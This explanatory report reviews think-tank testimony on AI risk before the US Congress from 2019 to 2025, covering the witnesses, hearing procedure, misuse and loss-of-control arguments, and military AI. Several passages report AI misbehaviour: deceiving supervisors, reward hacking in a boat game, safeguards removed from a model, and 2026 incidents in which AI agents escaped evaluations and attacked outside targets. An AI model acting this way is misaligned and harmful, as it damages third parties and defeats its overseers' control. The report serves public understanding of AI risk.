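# Think-tank witnesses on AI risk before the US Congress, 2019 to 2025

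## The witnesses, the hearings and how congressional testimony works

Committees of the US Congress call outside experts to testify when members are drafting laws, funding agencies or checking on the executive branch. Many of these experts work at think tanks, which research public policy and publish advice on it. Between 2019 and 2025, House and Senate committees heard testimony on artificial intelligence from five think-tank researchers: Jason Matheny of RAND, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress (IFP). Their testimony ranged from battlefield drones and engineered viruses to the sale of computer chips to China. Nearly all of their appearances were in 2023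 or later.

Much of what the witnesses discussed concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, given to a subcommittee in May 2025, Toner listed OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7, Google's Gemini 2.5, Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 3 as examples. She added that the companies at the frontier want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she described as AI about as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields. Other people define AGI differently, which affects forecasts of when it will arrive.

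A list of frontier systems goes out of date within months, so legislative proposals tend to rely on size instead. Developers produce a model in a training run, a long computation on many chips that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well on its training data. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a system, and engineers count it in operations, the individual pieces of arithmetic that chips perform. Scharre (2024), in *Preserving U.S. Military Advantage Amid Rapid Technological Change*, told senators that the computing hardware used to train leading systems had grown ten billionfold since 2010 and was doubling every six months. Those two figures don't quite fit together, because ten billionfold growth is about 33 doublings, which would take more than sixteen years at six months each. Either figure still implies much faster growth than Moore's law, the 24-month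 doubling in chip performance that he was using as the comparison.

### The five witnesses and their institutions

Matheny testified more often than the others, once as head of CSET and four times as president and chief executive of RAND. Matheny (2023) summarised his career in *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*. He had directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which develops new technology for US intelligence agencies, and then worked at the White House, on the National Security Council and in the science office. He also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in its 2019 defence authorisation law.

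RAND is a nonprofit, nonpartisan research organisation that has worked on national security for about 75 years. It also has unusually close ties to the government. According to Matheny's testimony in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), RAND manages four federally funded research and development centres, one each for the Secretaries of Defense, the Air Force, the Army and Homeland Security.

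CSET, a Georgetown University think tank founded by Matheny, studies what new technologies mean for security, with a focus on AI. Toner was its director of strategy and foundational research grants at both of her committee hearings. She had also served on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2021 to 2023, which explains her place on the panel in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024). That hearing was subtitled "Insiders' Perspectives", and she appeared alongside former employees of OpenAI and Google. By April 2026, CSET (2026) described her as its interim executive director.

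Scharre was executive vice president and director of studies at CNAS, a Washington think tank that works on defence and national security. He served in the Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion in Iraq and Afghanistan before moving to the Pentagon. There, according to CNAS's *Paul Scharre*, he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons.

Allen directed the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies at CSIS, a large foreign-policy and security institute in Washington, when he testified in September 2023 and April 2025. By December 2025 his title was senior adviser. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) told senators that he had spent three years as director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and had taken part in talks on AI with China's military. Before that, he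 had worked mostly in corporate strategy at companies working on AI, semiconductors, robotics and space systems.

Fist testified once, as director of emerging technology policy at IFP, a Washington think tank that works on science and innovation policy. He had earlier worked on AI chips as a fellow at CNAS.

These five careers overlap considerably. Matheny founded the centre where Toner works, Fist came from Scharre's institution, and Allen published a report on China's AI strategy with CNAS in 2019. In September 2023, one Senate panel consisted entirely of witnesses from three of the five institutions, with Allen joined by RAND's Jeff Alstott and CSET's Dewey Murdick. Agreement among these witnesses is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views separately.

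### From the invitation to the printed record

The majority party in the chamber chairs each committee and normally chooses most of the witnesses. The minority party usually chooses at least one, through its senior member on the committee (the "ranking member"). Most of this happens in private, but the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records an argument at Matheny's hearing on 8 March 2023 that made it public.

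Gary Peters, the Democratic chairman, said that planning had begun a month earlier. His side had presented three witnesses to the ranking member, and staff from both parties had interviewed each of them, as they did for every hearing. He said the Republicans had proposed their witness, the psychologist Jordan Peterson, at 8 p.m. on the Friday before, two business days ahead of the hearing, and asked that he appear by video. Peters wanted him to attend in person and be interviewed like the others. Ron Johnson, acting as ranking member, replied that the majority should not vet a minority witness. He read extracts from Peterson's statement and said that no Republicans would attend. The transcript lists Johnson and Rick Scott as present, but its contents page lists no Republican speaker after Johnson. Matheny seems to have taken questions that day only from Democrats and the independent Kyrsten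 Sinema.

Rows like this are useful because committees publish witness lists without marking which party invited each witness. Sometimes the distinction hardly applies. Maggie Hassan, who chaired the September 2023 panel, opened it by thanking the Republican Mitt Romney and his staff for working with hers on the hearing.

An invited witness files a written statement, which the committee prints with the transcript. These statements usually arrive late, and Johnson said that in six years as chairman he had rarely received one much more than a day before the hearing. A written statement can be far longer than a spoken one, and witnesses use the extra space. Allen's statement for December 2025 has more than thirty footnotes, on subjects from the cost of the Apollo programme to Tesla's suppliers in Shanghai. Scharre attached a reading list and a curriculum vitae to his.

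Members speak first at a hearing. *Transcript* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) reproduces the April 2025 hearing on DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, where four members gave opening statements before any witness spoke. The chairman, Jay Obernolte, then recognised each witness for five minutes. Some committees also put witnesses under oath, as Hassan did with Allen and his two colleagues in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). Five minutes is enough for one argument and a few examples. Allen used his to say that the cost and difficulty of armed drones, biological pathogens and convincing forged media were falling.

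Members then question the panel in turn, usually for about five minutes each. The questions can take a witness well away from the prepared text, so readers need both the written and the spoken record. Toner said the focus of her statement for 7 May 2025 was trade secrets and competition. At the hearing, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025), she also called the US restrictions on selling advanced chips abroad "a huge success", before softening that to "the signs of being a huge success". A witness who never mentioned a subject may not have been asked about it, so we can infer little about their opinion from the silence.

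After a hearing, members can send witnesses questions for the record, which the witnesses answer in writing. The answers get less attention than they deserve. In the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the printed record of a June 2023 hearing, Matheny's written statement takes up about five pages and his answers to later questions about eleven. Four of the five witnesses on that panel have answers in the appendix. Members submitted no questions for the record after a hearing on military AI a month later, which is recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2023).

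Think-tank witnesses also tend to open or close with a disclaimer. Allen told each panel that CSIS takes no policy positions and that his views were his own. Scharre appended CNAS's policy on intellectual independence, which says that testimony reflects only its author's views and that the centre does not lobby. *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Miller, 2025), the testimony of Chris Miller of the American Enterprise Institute, who appeared on the same panel as Allen in December 2025, has a similar notice on its first page. So it is wrong to write that "CSIS told Congress" something when Allen did. The institution still matters, though, because a chairman introduces every witness by title and employer, and the title is part of the reason for the invitation.

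### Before and after 2023

From 2019 to 2022, only one committee appearance by any of the five stands out. On 10 September 2020, Matheny, who then ran CSET, testified at the House Budget Committee's hearing on jobs and economic recovery, *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, and the Workforce*. His testimony, which CSET published as *Preparing the U.S. Economy for an AI Future Through Wise Policy Choices*, was optimistic. He said that the United States led the world in AI by most measures and that workers would adapt to it as they had to every technology since the Industrial Revolution. He asked for easier permanent residency for foreign scientists, more domestic chipmaking, and funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to build a national test bed for AI. He also wanted the United States and its allies to enforce export controls, meaning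 legal limits on sales abroad, on the machines that make advanced chips.

Congress was interested in AI in those years, but committees mostly called other people to testify. Witnesses at the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a hearing on the technology's social and ethical implications, included Jack Clark of OpenAI and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League. A week after Matheny's Budget hearing, a House Armed Services subcommittee reviewed the work of the national commission he sat on, at its hearing *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2020). Scharre had testified in January 2018, on whether the US military was ready for a future war.

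OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the chairmen of the 2023 hearings mentioned it repeatedly. At the Senate Armed Services subcommittee in April, Joe Manchin spoke of the "seeming overnight success" of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, and Mike Rounds asked how Congress could weigh the demand for more AI research against calls to pause development. Frank Lucas, opening the House Science hearing in June, said that applications like ChatGPT had "taken the world by storm". By September Hassan was complaining that Congress had attended to many of AI's public-safety risks but less to catastrophic ones, such as AI that helps terrorists build unconventional weapons.

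That shift suited people who had spent years on AI and national security, and Matheny's testimony changed with it. In February 2023 he told the House Intelligence Committee that AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms) posed "grave security challenges for which we are currently unprepared". The venue surely explains some of the difference from his 2020 remarks, since a budget committee asks about jobs and an intelligence committee asks about threats. But the technology had also advanced, and it is hard to separate the two effects from the transcripts alone.

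The table lists the committee appearances of all five. The last column gives the witness's main request or message, or the subject the committee set.

| Date | Witness | Committee | Hearing | Main request, message or subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 Sep 2020 | Matheny, for CSET | House Budget Committee | Machines, Artificial Intelligence, and the Workforce | Fund AI testing at NIST; secure the supply of chips |
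| 28 Feb 2023 | Matheny, for RAND | House Intelligence | Open panel with heads of research organisations | Gather more intelligence on AI and synthetic biology abroad |
| 8 Mar 2023 | Matheny | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee | Artificial Intelligence: Risks and Opportunities | Subject: risks of AI and possible safeguards |
| 19 Apr 2023 | Matheny | Senate Armed Services Committee, cybersecurity subcommittee | State of AI and machine learning applications to improve Defense Department operations | Control chip exports; make companies report large chip clusters and training runs |
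| 22 Jun 2023 | Matheny | House Science, Space, and Technology Committee | Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest | Subject: how to support AI innovation in the national interest |
| 19 Sep 2023 | Allen | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, emerging threats subcommittee | Advanced Technology: Examining Threats to National Security | Dangerous technologies are getting cheaper and simpler |
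| 19 Oct 2023 | Scharre | House Armed Services, cyber and innovation subcommittee | Can It Work? Outside Perspectives on DOD's Replicator Program | Subject: the Pentagon's plan to field thousands of autonomous systems |
| 12 Mar 2024 | Scharre | Senate Armed Services | Global Security Challenges and U.S. Strategy | Bring commercial technology into the military faster |
| 17 Sep 2024 | Toner | Senate Judiciary Committee, privacy and technology subcommittee | Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives | Subject: oversight of AI, as people from inside the companies see it |
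| 8 Apr 2025 | Allen and Fist | House Science, research and technology subcommittee | DeepSeek: A Deep Dive | Subject: DeepSeek's models and the US response |
| 7 May 2025 | Toner | House Judiciary, courts and AI subcommittee | Protecting Our Edge: Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race | Protect AI companies' secrets, and monitor what they build |
| 2 Dec 2025 | Allen | Senate Foreign Relations, East Asia subcommittee | Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership | Denying China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment has helped the US lead |

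Toner testified again in April 2026, to the Senate Judiciary Committee, after the period covered here.

### Commission hearings and closed forums

Lists of these witnesses' congressional testimony often also include Toner's appearance on 7 June 2019 and Allen's on 13 April 2023 before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which is not a congressional committee. Congress created the commission by statute, and it holds hearings and reports to Congress, but its commissioners are not members of Congress and cannot vote on a bill. The letter at the front of the commission's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019) notifies Senator Chuck Grassley and Speaker Nancy Pelosi that the hearing has taken place, a notice that a committee would hardly need to send. One commissioner, James Talent, has testified before a U.S. Senate committee.

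The confusion is understandable because both hearings met in the Dirksen Senate Office Building, and CNAS lists the testimony of its fellow Elsa Kania, who appeared on the same panel as Toner, as congressional testimony. In *Opening Statement of Commissioner Thea Lee*, Lee (2019) thanked the Senate Finance Committee for helping to find the room. The difference does not weaken the evidence itself. Toner argued at her hearing that AI is not a typical dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses). She also warned, in CSET's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion*, that any restrictions that are not highly targeted would harm the United States. Allen's statement in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (Allen, 2023) is one of his longer treatments of Chinese military AI.

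Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hosted nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023, and invited company heads, researchers and advocates to talk to senators behind closed doors. The forums were not hearings, as no committee questioned the guests in public and the Senate printed no transcript. Some participants released written statements, which are good evidence of their views but are not testimony.

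When Romney welcomed Allen, Alstott and Murdick on 19 September 2023, he said senators had been getting many briefings from "various luminaries in the technology community". He doubted that those people were as close to the detail of AI as the three researchers were. He may have had in mind the first forum, held six days earlier.

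## Dangers of advanced AI as the witnesses described them

Witnesses warned Congress about several different dangers from AI, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. Misuse means that a person uses a working system to do harm, for example by writing a cyber weapon, engineering a pathogen or spreading forged video. An accident is unintended harm that happens because the system failed or followed its instructions in a way its makers had not foreseen. Loss of control is a much worse kind of accident, in which an AI system is so capable that people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Theft or diversion gives a foreign government or a criminal group a model or the chips that run it.

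Matheny and Allen talked mostly about misuse. Toner built a whole statement around loss of control. (Scharre's main worry in 2024, that the US military would take up new technology too slowly, is a danger of having too little AI.)

### Matheny's warnings of early 2023

Matheny gave two short statements on AI within eight days. On 28 February, he told the House Intelligence Committee that two technologies stood out for their speed and range of uses. He said synthetic biology could let a state, a group or a single person build new viruses able to kill many millions of people, deliberately or by mistake. AI could produce new cyber weapons, as well as disinformation attacks on an unprecedented scale.

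By 8 March the biological danger was being counted as a danger of AI. Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, listed the design of advanced biological weapons beside cyber weapons and disinformation. He also asked for more spending on biodefence, because AI might help to design pathogens far more destructive than natural ones. The hearing was only about AI, which may be why he presented the danger this way. He did not explain how AI would help. A chatbot could explain laboratory methods to someone without training, or a specialised model could propose new genetic sequences to someone who already has it. Stopping these two kinds of attacker would take different defences.

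His footnotes in March support his claims about the American lead in AI, China's plan to be the main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Chinese and Russian work on military AI. None of them supports the three threats, so readers have to take his word for those. He had run research for the intelligence agencies, which gives his word some weight, but the claims are hard to check.

Most of his analysis was about why the government would cope badly, and he gave four reasons:

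- Companies drive the technology, and they often sit outside the frameworks that govern national security. (In the House version, they sit outside what the intelligence agencies make it a priority to watch.)
- The technology usually moves faster than the government can change its policies or its organisation.
- Judging the technology takes expertise that is concentrated in the private sector, and national security agencies have rarely drawn on it.
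- The technology lacks the usual intelligence signatures, meaning the observable traces that tell an analyst what somebody is doing. A missile test has such traces. A request for computer code looks much the same whether the person wants to repair a system or break into it.

The March version added that analysts could not attribute an attack with certainty.

The first three reasons are about institutions and would apply to many other commercial technologies. Matheny applied all four to synthetic biology in February. They explain why agencies might notice a threat late but don't show that the threat exists.

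Matheny's point about the missing signature holds for using a finished model, but much less for building one. Training a large model leaves traces because it takes thousands of advanced chips, and in the same statement he suggested tracking where such chips go and what their owners use them for. Those traces largely explain why so many of the witnesses' proposals concerned chips and training runs.

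The March statement briefly mentions accidents and theft. He wanted federal buyers to require measures against systems misbehaving "due to accidents or adversaries", and he said that thieves could steal computing hardware or enemies could subvert it. Neither statement mentions loss of control.

### The Homeland Security panel of 19 September 2023

Allen, Alstott and Murdick described the dangers to Maggie Hassan's subcommittee in rather different ways. Allen focused on cost, arguing that activities that once needed a government now need a company or a few people, which is good except where the high cost had kept people safe.

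His example for drones was the Battle of Mosul in 2016, when the Islamic State flew more than 300 drone missions in one month, about 100 of them to deliver explosives. A typical drone cost $650. For pathogens, he compared the American bioweapons programme of the Second World War, which had roughly 4,000 staff and a budget of $40 million, with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s with a handful of trained scientists. The sect failed but completed many of the steps. Gene-editing tools have since become cheap enough for amateurs.

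Only Allen's third case, forged media, was mainly about AI. His written statement to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee cites three frauds, reported in 2019, in which criminals imitated chief executives' voices and stole millions of dollars. It also describes the fake video of March 2022 in which Ukraine's president appeared to surrender. That video was poor and fooled few people, and Allen expected later ones to be better. He pointed to the attempted coup in Turkey, where the president rallied the public through a live video call, and asked what a forgery might have done at that moment. (He dated the coup to 2015. It happened in July 2016.)

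Allen wrote that the United States had no significant problem with drone terrorism at the time, with or without AI, but that the technical means for it were in place. He compared this to ransomware, which was feasible for years before criminals widely adopted it. The analogy is fair, but it can't be used to predict which feasible crimes will become common.

In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) stated that existing AI models could already help non-state actors with attacks that would cause pandemics, from conception through implementation. Without safeguards, he wrote, the barriers would keep falling until one person could cause a pandemic that killed millions. He singled out biology because someone who knows how to make a nuclear bomb still has to get fissile material, whereas human cells manufacture a virus. On this view, lack of knowledge has been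 the last barrier to a biological attack, and AI lowers that barrier.

He also wanted developers to secure their models against theft and leaks, and he warned that nobody can stop a model from spreading once its developer has published it in full. He wrote that released models still behaved in unsafe and unexpected ways, and that the sciences of explaining and testing them were at an early stage.

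Alstott's claim about pandemics has no footnote, and he was more cautious at the hearing. Hassan told him that a researcher had got instructions for a biological weapon out of Meta's AI system for $800 and a few hours' work. When she asked whether there was a risk, he said yes and added that RAND was still working out how large it was. According to the transcript of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, RAND was running an experiment that compared how well teams with and without AI could design a biological weapon, and he could not discuss interim results. RAND published its findings in January 2024. The plans that teams wrote with a language model were not significantly more workable than those of teams that had only the internet. This undercuts the word "already" in his written statement, though it does not refute his forecast about future systems. Hassan's $800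 example is even weaker evidence, since it shows that people can remove safeguards cheaply but not whether the instructions were correct.

Murdick disagreed with Alstott at the same hearing. He said that "the information barrier is already extremely low", so chatbots might change less than people feared, and other measures, such as screening synthetic DNA orders and managing genomic data better, probably deserved priority. Both men could be partly right. If the knowledge is already easy to find, AI adds little, and the real barrier is laboratory skill. Aum Shinrikyo fits that reading fairly well, because it had trained people and still failed. Alstott could answer that an AI system might one day coach an unskilled person through the laboratory work, which a library can't do. Their remedies were similar, as Alstott also wanted DNA screening.

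Murdick also warned that AI could aid ordinary crime by helping novices start fires or steal cars, improving targeted phishing, and letting illegal drug makers buy ingredients without setting off alerts. He said superintelligent systems did not exist and nobody really knew how to build them, so the government should monitor for them. Asked how much time there was, he said that collecting reports of present harms was urgent, but that there was some time before anything like Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

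Mitt Romney said that he was more terrified of AI than hopeful about it and that the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". He also admitted that he understood about half of the recommendations, and he doubted that the Senate could write the detailed safeguards the witnesses wanted. Allen replied that electricity had been a disaster for safety when it was new, and that companies and agencies had made it safe through deliberate work. He said that AI was neither inherently safe nor inherently dangerous.

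A video of a real face contains faint changes of colour with each heartbeat, which software can detect and the eye can't. Allen suggested forbidding the makers of video forgery software to imitate these changes, so that analysts could always identify a fake. Romney pointed out that China, Russia and Iran would ignore the rule. Allen conceded this and said that the rule would stop amateurs, but that countering foreign intelligence services would require something else. The same limitation applies to safeguards against most of the misuse threats, because a measure that defeats an untrained criminal may do nothing against a state.

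Hassan hoped for AI that criminals could not easily abuse and for chips that would run only safe systems. Murdick told her that he knew of no clear way to build such controls into hardware. James Lankford kept pressing for a definition of "responsible AI" that could go into a statute. He also worried that data could be diverted if a company with access to government records later sold a stake to a Chinese firm.

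### Sceptical testimony on the same day

Lankford also questioned witnesses that day at the Senate Intelligence Committee, where two of the three had come partly to calm people down. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that human-level intelligence was still out of reach. In Hendrix's transcript, LeCun describes the history of AI as a series of new ideas that people expected to produce machines as intelligent as humans, but that each solved only some problems. He said language models were fluent but unreliable and could not plan or reason. He expected systems that could plan in the real world to arrive over the following decade.

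LeCun made two arguments against the fear of misuse. He said developers had been releasing open language models for three years and the predicted harm had not occurred. He also argued that AI is the best defence against AI misuse, because well-meaning people outnumber malicious ones and have more resources. He cited Meta's use of AI to remove terrorist propaganda and other banned material.

LeCun's evidence came from social media, where a company can delete a harmful post after it appears. The argument is much less reassuring about an engineered virus, which no company can take down. Three quiet years with weaker models are also weak evidence about stronger ones. LeCun had an obvious interest too, since his employer, Meta, was the leading American company giving away its models. He said he opposed any requirement to open models, and asked only that Congress not regulate open ones out of existence.

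Mark Warner, the chairman, was not reassured and said the tools already on the market could do massive damage to trust in elections and financial markets. He said ChatGPT's safeguards had failed quickly under pressure, and he doubted that testing before release could catch everything. The first version of Facebook would have passed a test of whether it brought people together, he said, but nobody would have foreseen its effects on mental health or its use by Russia. LeCun answered that regulation exists because the public should not simply trust vendors with products such as driver assistance. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS, the third witness, thought current models were more capable than LeCun had suggested. He thought their ability to retrieve knowledge and talk through a problem was already valuable in military planning.

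Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asked senators to "keep calm and avoid over-hyping China's AI capabilities". He argued that China was good at producing breakthroughs but bad at spreading them through its economy, and counted 29 Chinese universities that met a basic standard for training AI engineers, against 159 American ones. American models also outscored Chinese ones on prompts written in Chinese. Ding's argument somewhat eases the fear of diversion, since a stolen model is less useful to a country that can't put it to wide use, but it applies less if the thief is an intelligence service with one narrow purpose. Lankford pressed him on joint research with Chinese partners, and argued that sharing a technology while it is still being invented is riskier than selling a finished product.

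Ding sounded more worried about accidents than LeCun did. Jon Ossoff thought the discussion was "a little bit overweight risk", but asked what could go wrong if AI spread too fast. Ding described an OpenAI experiment in which a system learned to play a boat-racing game. The programmers had rewarded the system for scoring points, and it learned that crashing the boat earned them fastest. (In OpenAI's own 2016 account, the boat circles a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finishes the race.) Ding later said that everybody involved had been trying to do the right thing and the accident happened anyway. He did not think society should leave safety to the vendors.

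Marco Rubio raised the danger that a dictator's AI system, fed with flattering data, might lead him to think the moment had come to invade. Jensen agreed that models could add to a leader's misjudgement, but said more data might also steady some decisions.

### Toner's argument about AGI and control

A year later, Toner gave the fullest account of loss of control of any of the five at these hearings. In Toner (2024), *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, she said she had chosen the subject on which people in AI companies and people in Washington were furthest apart.

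Toner wrote that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI were all trying to build AGI, and that their scientists regarded this as a serious goal, although outsiders often took it for science fiction or marketing. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher on the same panel, also said in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that companies were raising billions of dollars for this purpose. But the companies may not all mean the same thing by AGI. Toner described it as AI "roughly as smart as a human", whereas OpenAI defines it as a highly autonomous system that beats humans at most economically valuable work. She thought that policy didn't need a perfect definition, because the investment and the progress were real on any definition.

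Toner said many insiders thought AGI was achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. This is credible as a report of what people believed. Saunders told the subcommittee under oath that three years was plausible. In 2023, even LeCun, imagining human-level systems, put them "a decade or two from now", which falls within Toner's longer range, though he added that the number might be wrong.

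Toner's account is much weaker as a forecast. The people she described work on the technology and raise money on its promise, so they have the best information but also a motive for optimism. Toner did not endorse the short estimates. She wrote that she did not know how long there was to prepare, and that significant action was needed now even if there were a decade or two.

Her next step carries the most weight and has the thinnest support. Many chief executives and respected experts, she wrote, think it possible, "even likely", that people would be unable to control an AI smarter than themselves, with disastrous results. In her spoken statement she said that the worst case was literal human extinction. The footnote quotes four people:

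- Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the bad case was "lights out for all of us".
- Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, thought humanity had a better than even chance of surviving, and put the chance of a superintelligence taking over at much more than 1 per cent.
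- Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, said that the future would be good for the AIs regardless and that it would be nice if it were good for humans too.

The quotations show that prominent developers take the danger seriously and consider disaster possible, but none of the four calls it likely. Amodei's figure could cover misuse as well as loss of control, and Altman gave no probability. Saunders came closer to describing a mechanism. He said that developers train current systems by having human supervisors reward good behaviour, and that a more capable system might learn to manipulate its supervisors or hide misbehaviour until after release.

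Toner's claim about the state of the science is the best supported. She wrote that there was no agreed method for measuring progress towards AGI or the risks of a given model, and that existing safety techniques were superficial fixes that would probably fail as systems improved. Alstott had said much the same a year earlier. LeCun, who disagreed with both of them about the danger, described the AI he hoped to build as more controllable than existing systems.

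Companies argued that it was too early to regulate because the science was young. Toner answered that they were building the systems and selling them to hundreds of millions of people anyway. A sceptic could reply that nobody can show the danger is large without good measurements.

Her last premise concerned commercial pressure. She wrote that some companies do only as much safety work as the launch date allows, when they should set the date by a clear safety standard. Richard Blumenthal asked what she had seen on OpenAI's board. According to Hendrix's transcript, she gave two examples, both from public reporting. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI had launched a voice assistant the day before a rival Google event, and insiders later complained that the company had not fully kept its safety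 commitments.

Two cases involving one company are a small sample, and Toner was hardly neutral about OpenAI, having left its board after the failed attempt to remove Altman. Still, Saunders said independently that OpenAI had repeatedly put speed ahead of rigour. Toner also criticised the company less harshly than Josh Hawley invited her to. When he read out Altman's description of its safety work, she said it was possible to call it accurate, but that the question was how much was enough and who decided. Asked whether OpenAI was doing enough, she said this depended entirely on how fast its research moved. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, and was "somewhat less concerned" if they were not.

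Toner concluded from this that "wait and see" was an inadequate policy. The measures she asked for, such as disclosure rules and research funding, would be useful against ordinary harms too. The immature science and the commercial pressure are nearly enough to justify them, even if AGI is decades away. A proposal to halt or forbid some kinds of development would also depend on the earlier steps of her argument, which rest on insiders' opinions. She seems to have understood this, since she described her measures as light-touch and useful whatever happened.

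At the same hearing, Saunders testified that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI employees, including himself, could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Most of the testimony on theft lacked this kind of first-hand evidence of a weakness, but he did not claim that anyone had exploited it.

### How the warnings compare with events in 2026

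The evidence on biology has changed least. The only randomised trial of AI help for novices in a working laboratory used models from mid-2025, and no comparable result for 2026 models seems to be public. Anthropic stated in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Alstott warned instead about a lone actor, a danger that has not been demonstrated.

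Matheny's warning about cyber weapons has held up better. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a version before release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off. According to The Next Web's report that month, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, unprompted, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, by tampering with software that others depended on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent.

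Agents have also behaved this way towards real organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to understand how the evaluation would score them. OpenAI contained them, and their behaviour was much closer to that of Ding's boat than to a machine seizing power, but they attacked a real company, while the boat was in a game.

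The incident is also relevant to Matheny's point about attribution. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems.

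## Military AI and the danger of adopting it too slowly

The armed services committees heard mostly about the danger that rivals would put working AI into their forces sooner than the United States, which would then lose a war or fail to deter one. They heard less about misuse or loss of control. Scharre argued this more fully than the other four witnesses, and he had held a similar view for years. Scharre (2018) told the House Armed Services Committee in *Readying the U.S. Military for Future Warfare* that the military was not ready for the threats it already faced. He cited a simulated war in which a Chinese missile strike could destroy more than 200 aircraft on the ground at American bases.

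### From research spending to procurement

Scharre began his statement of 12 March 2024 by saying that the Defense Department controlled 36 per cent of the world's spending on research and development in 1960 but only 3 per cent by 2024. He attributed the decline to a fall in the federal government's share of American research, from two-thirds to less than a quarter, and a fall in America's share of the world's research, from nearly 70 per cent to 30 per cent.

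Multiplied together, those two trends account for roughly a sixfold decline, but the drop from 36 to 3 is twelvefold. Most of the rest must come from the Pentagon's share of federal research, which on the same figures fell from about three-quarters to somewhere above 40 per cent. Scharre did not mention this shift, which was a choice about the federal budget.

The Pentagon's share may also have fallen while its research spending rose, if companies and other countries increased theirs faster, so the figure doesn't show that the Pentagon does less research than before or does it badly. It does suggest that most new technology now starts outside the Pentagon, which is enough to support the argument. Scharre added that doubling or tripling the defence research budget would still leave 90 per cent of innovation outside the defence sector. Tripling a 3 per cent share gives about 9 per cent, so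 the arithmetic holds if spending is a fair proxy for innovation. This is the strongest step in the statement because it rules out the obvious alternative of funding more defence research.

He compared training compute, which was doubling every six months, with the speed of missiles, which had grown far less since 2010. He concluded that the Pentagon should favour technologies "riding these exponential curves", from robotics and cyber operations to synthetic biology. The comparison is weak because training compute is an input and a missile's speed is a result. Developers got much of the growth in compute by buying more chips and running them for longer, and a model's abilities rise far more slowly than the compute used to train it. A commander needs to know how much better this year's system is at finding targets than last year's, and can't work that out from how fast compute doubles.

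Scharre had testified the previous October that major weapons programmes took an average of 11 years to get from their formal start to a first usable capability. With training compute doubling every six months, it would double 22 times in that period, a roughly four-millionfold increase. People writing requirements at the start of such a programme could not sensibly specify the AI it should contain at the end.

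The same reasoning applies much less to a ship's hull. When Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked whether the military still needed more ships and missiles, Scharre said it did and called the lack of numbers "a major problem". But he thought what the ships carried mattered more (*Hearing to Receive Testimony on Global Security Challenges and U.S. Strategy*, 2024).

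Scharre showed that the Pentagon is slow, but the argument also depends on China being quicker, and he gave little evidence for that. He said that both countries could draw on world-class technology companies. His one concrete example was a "rapid response small group" that China's military had set up in Shenzhen in 2018 to take up commercial technology. He gave no figures on how fast Chinese forces put AI to use.

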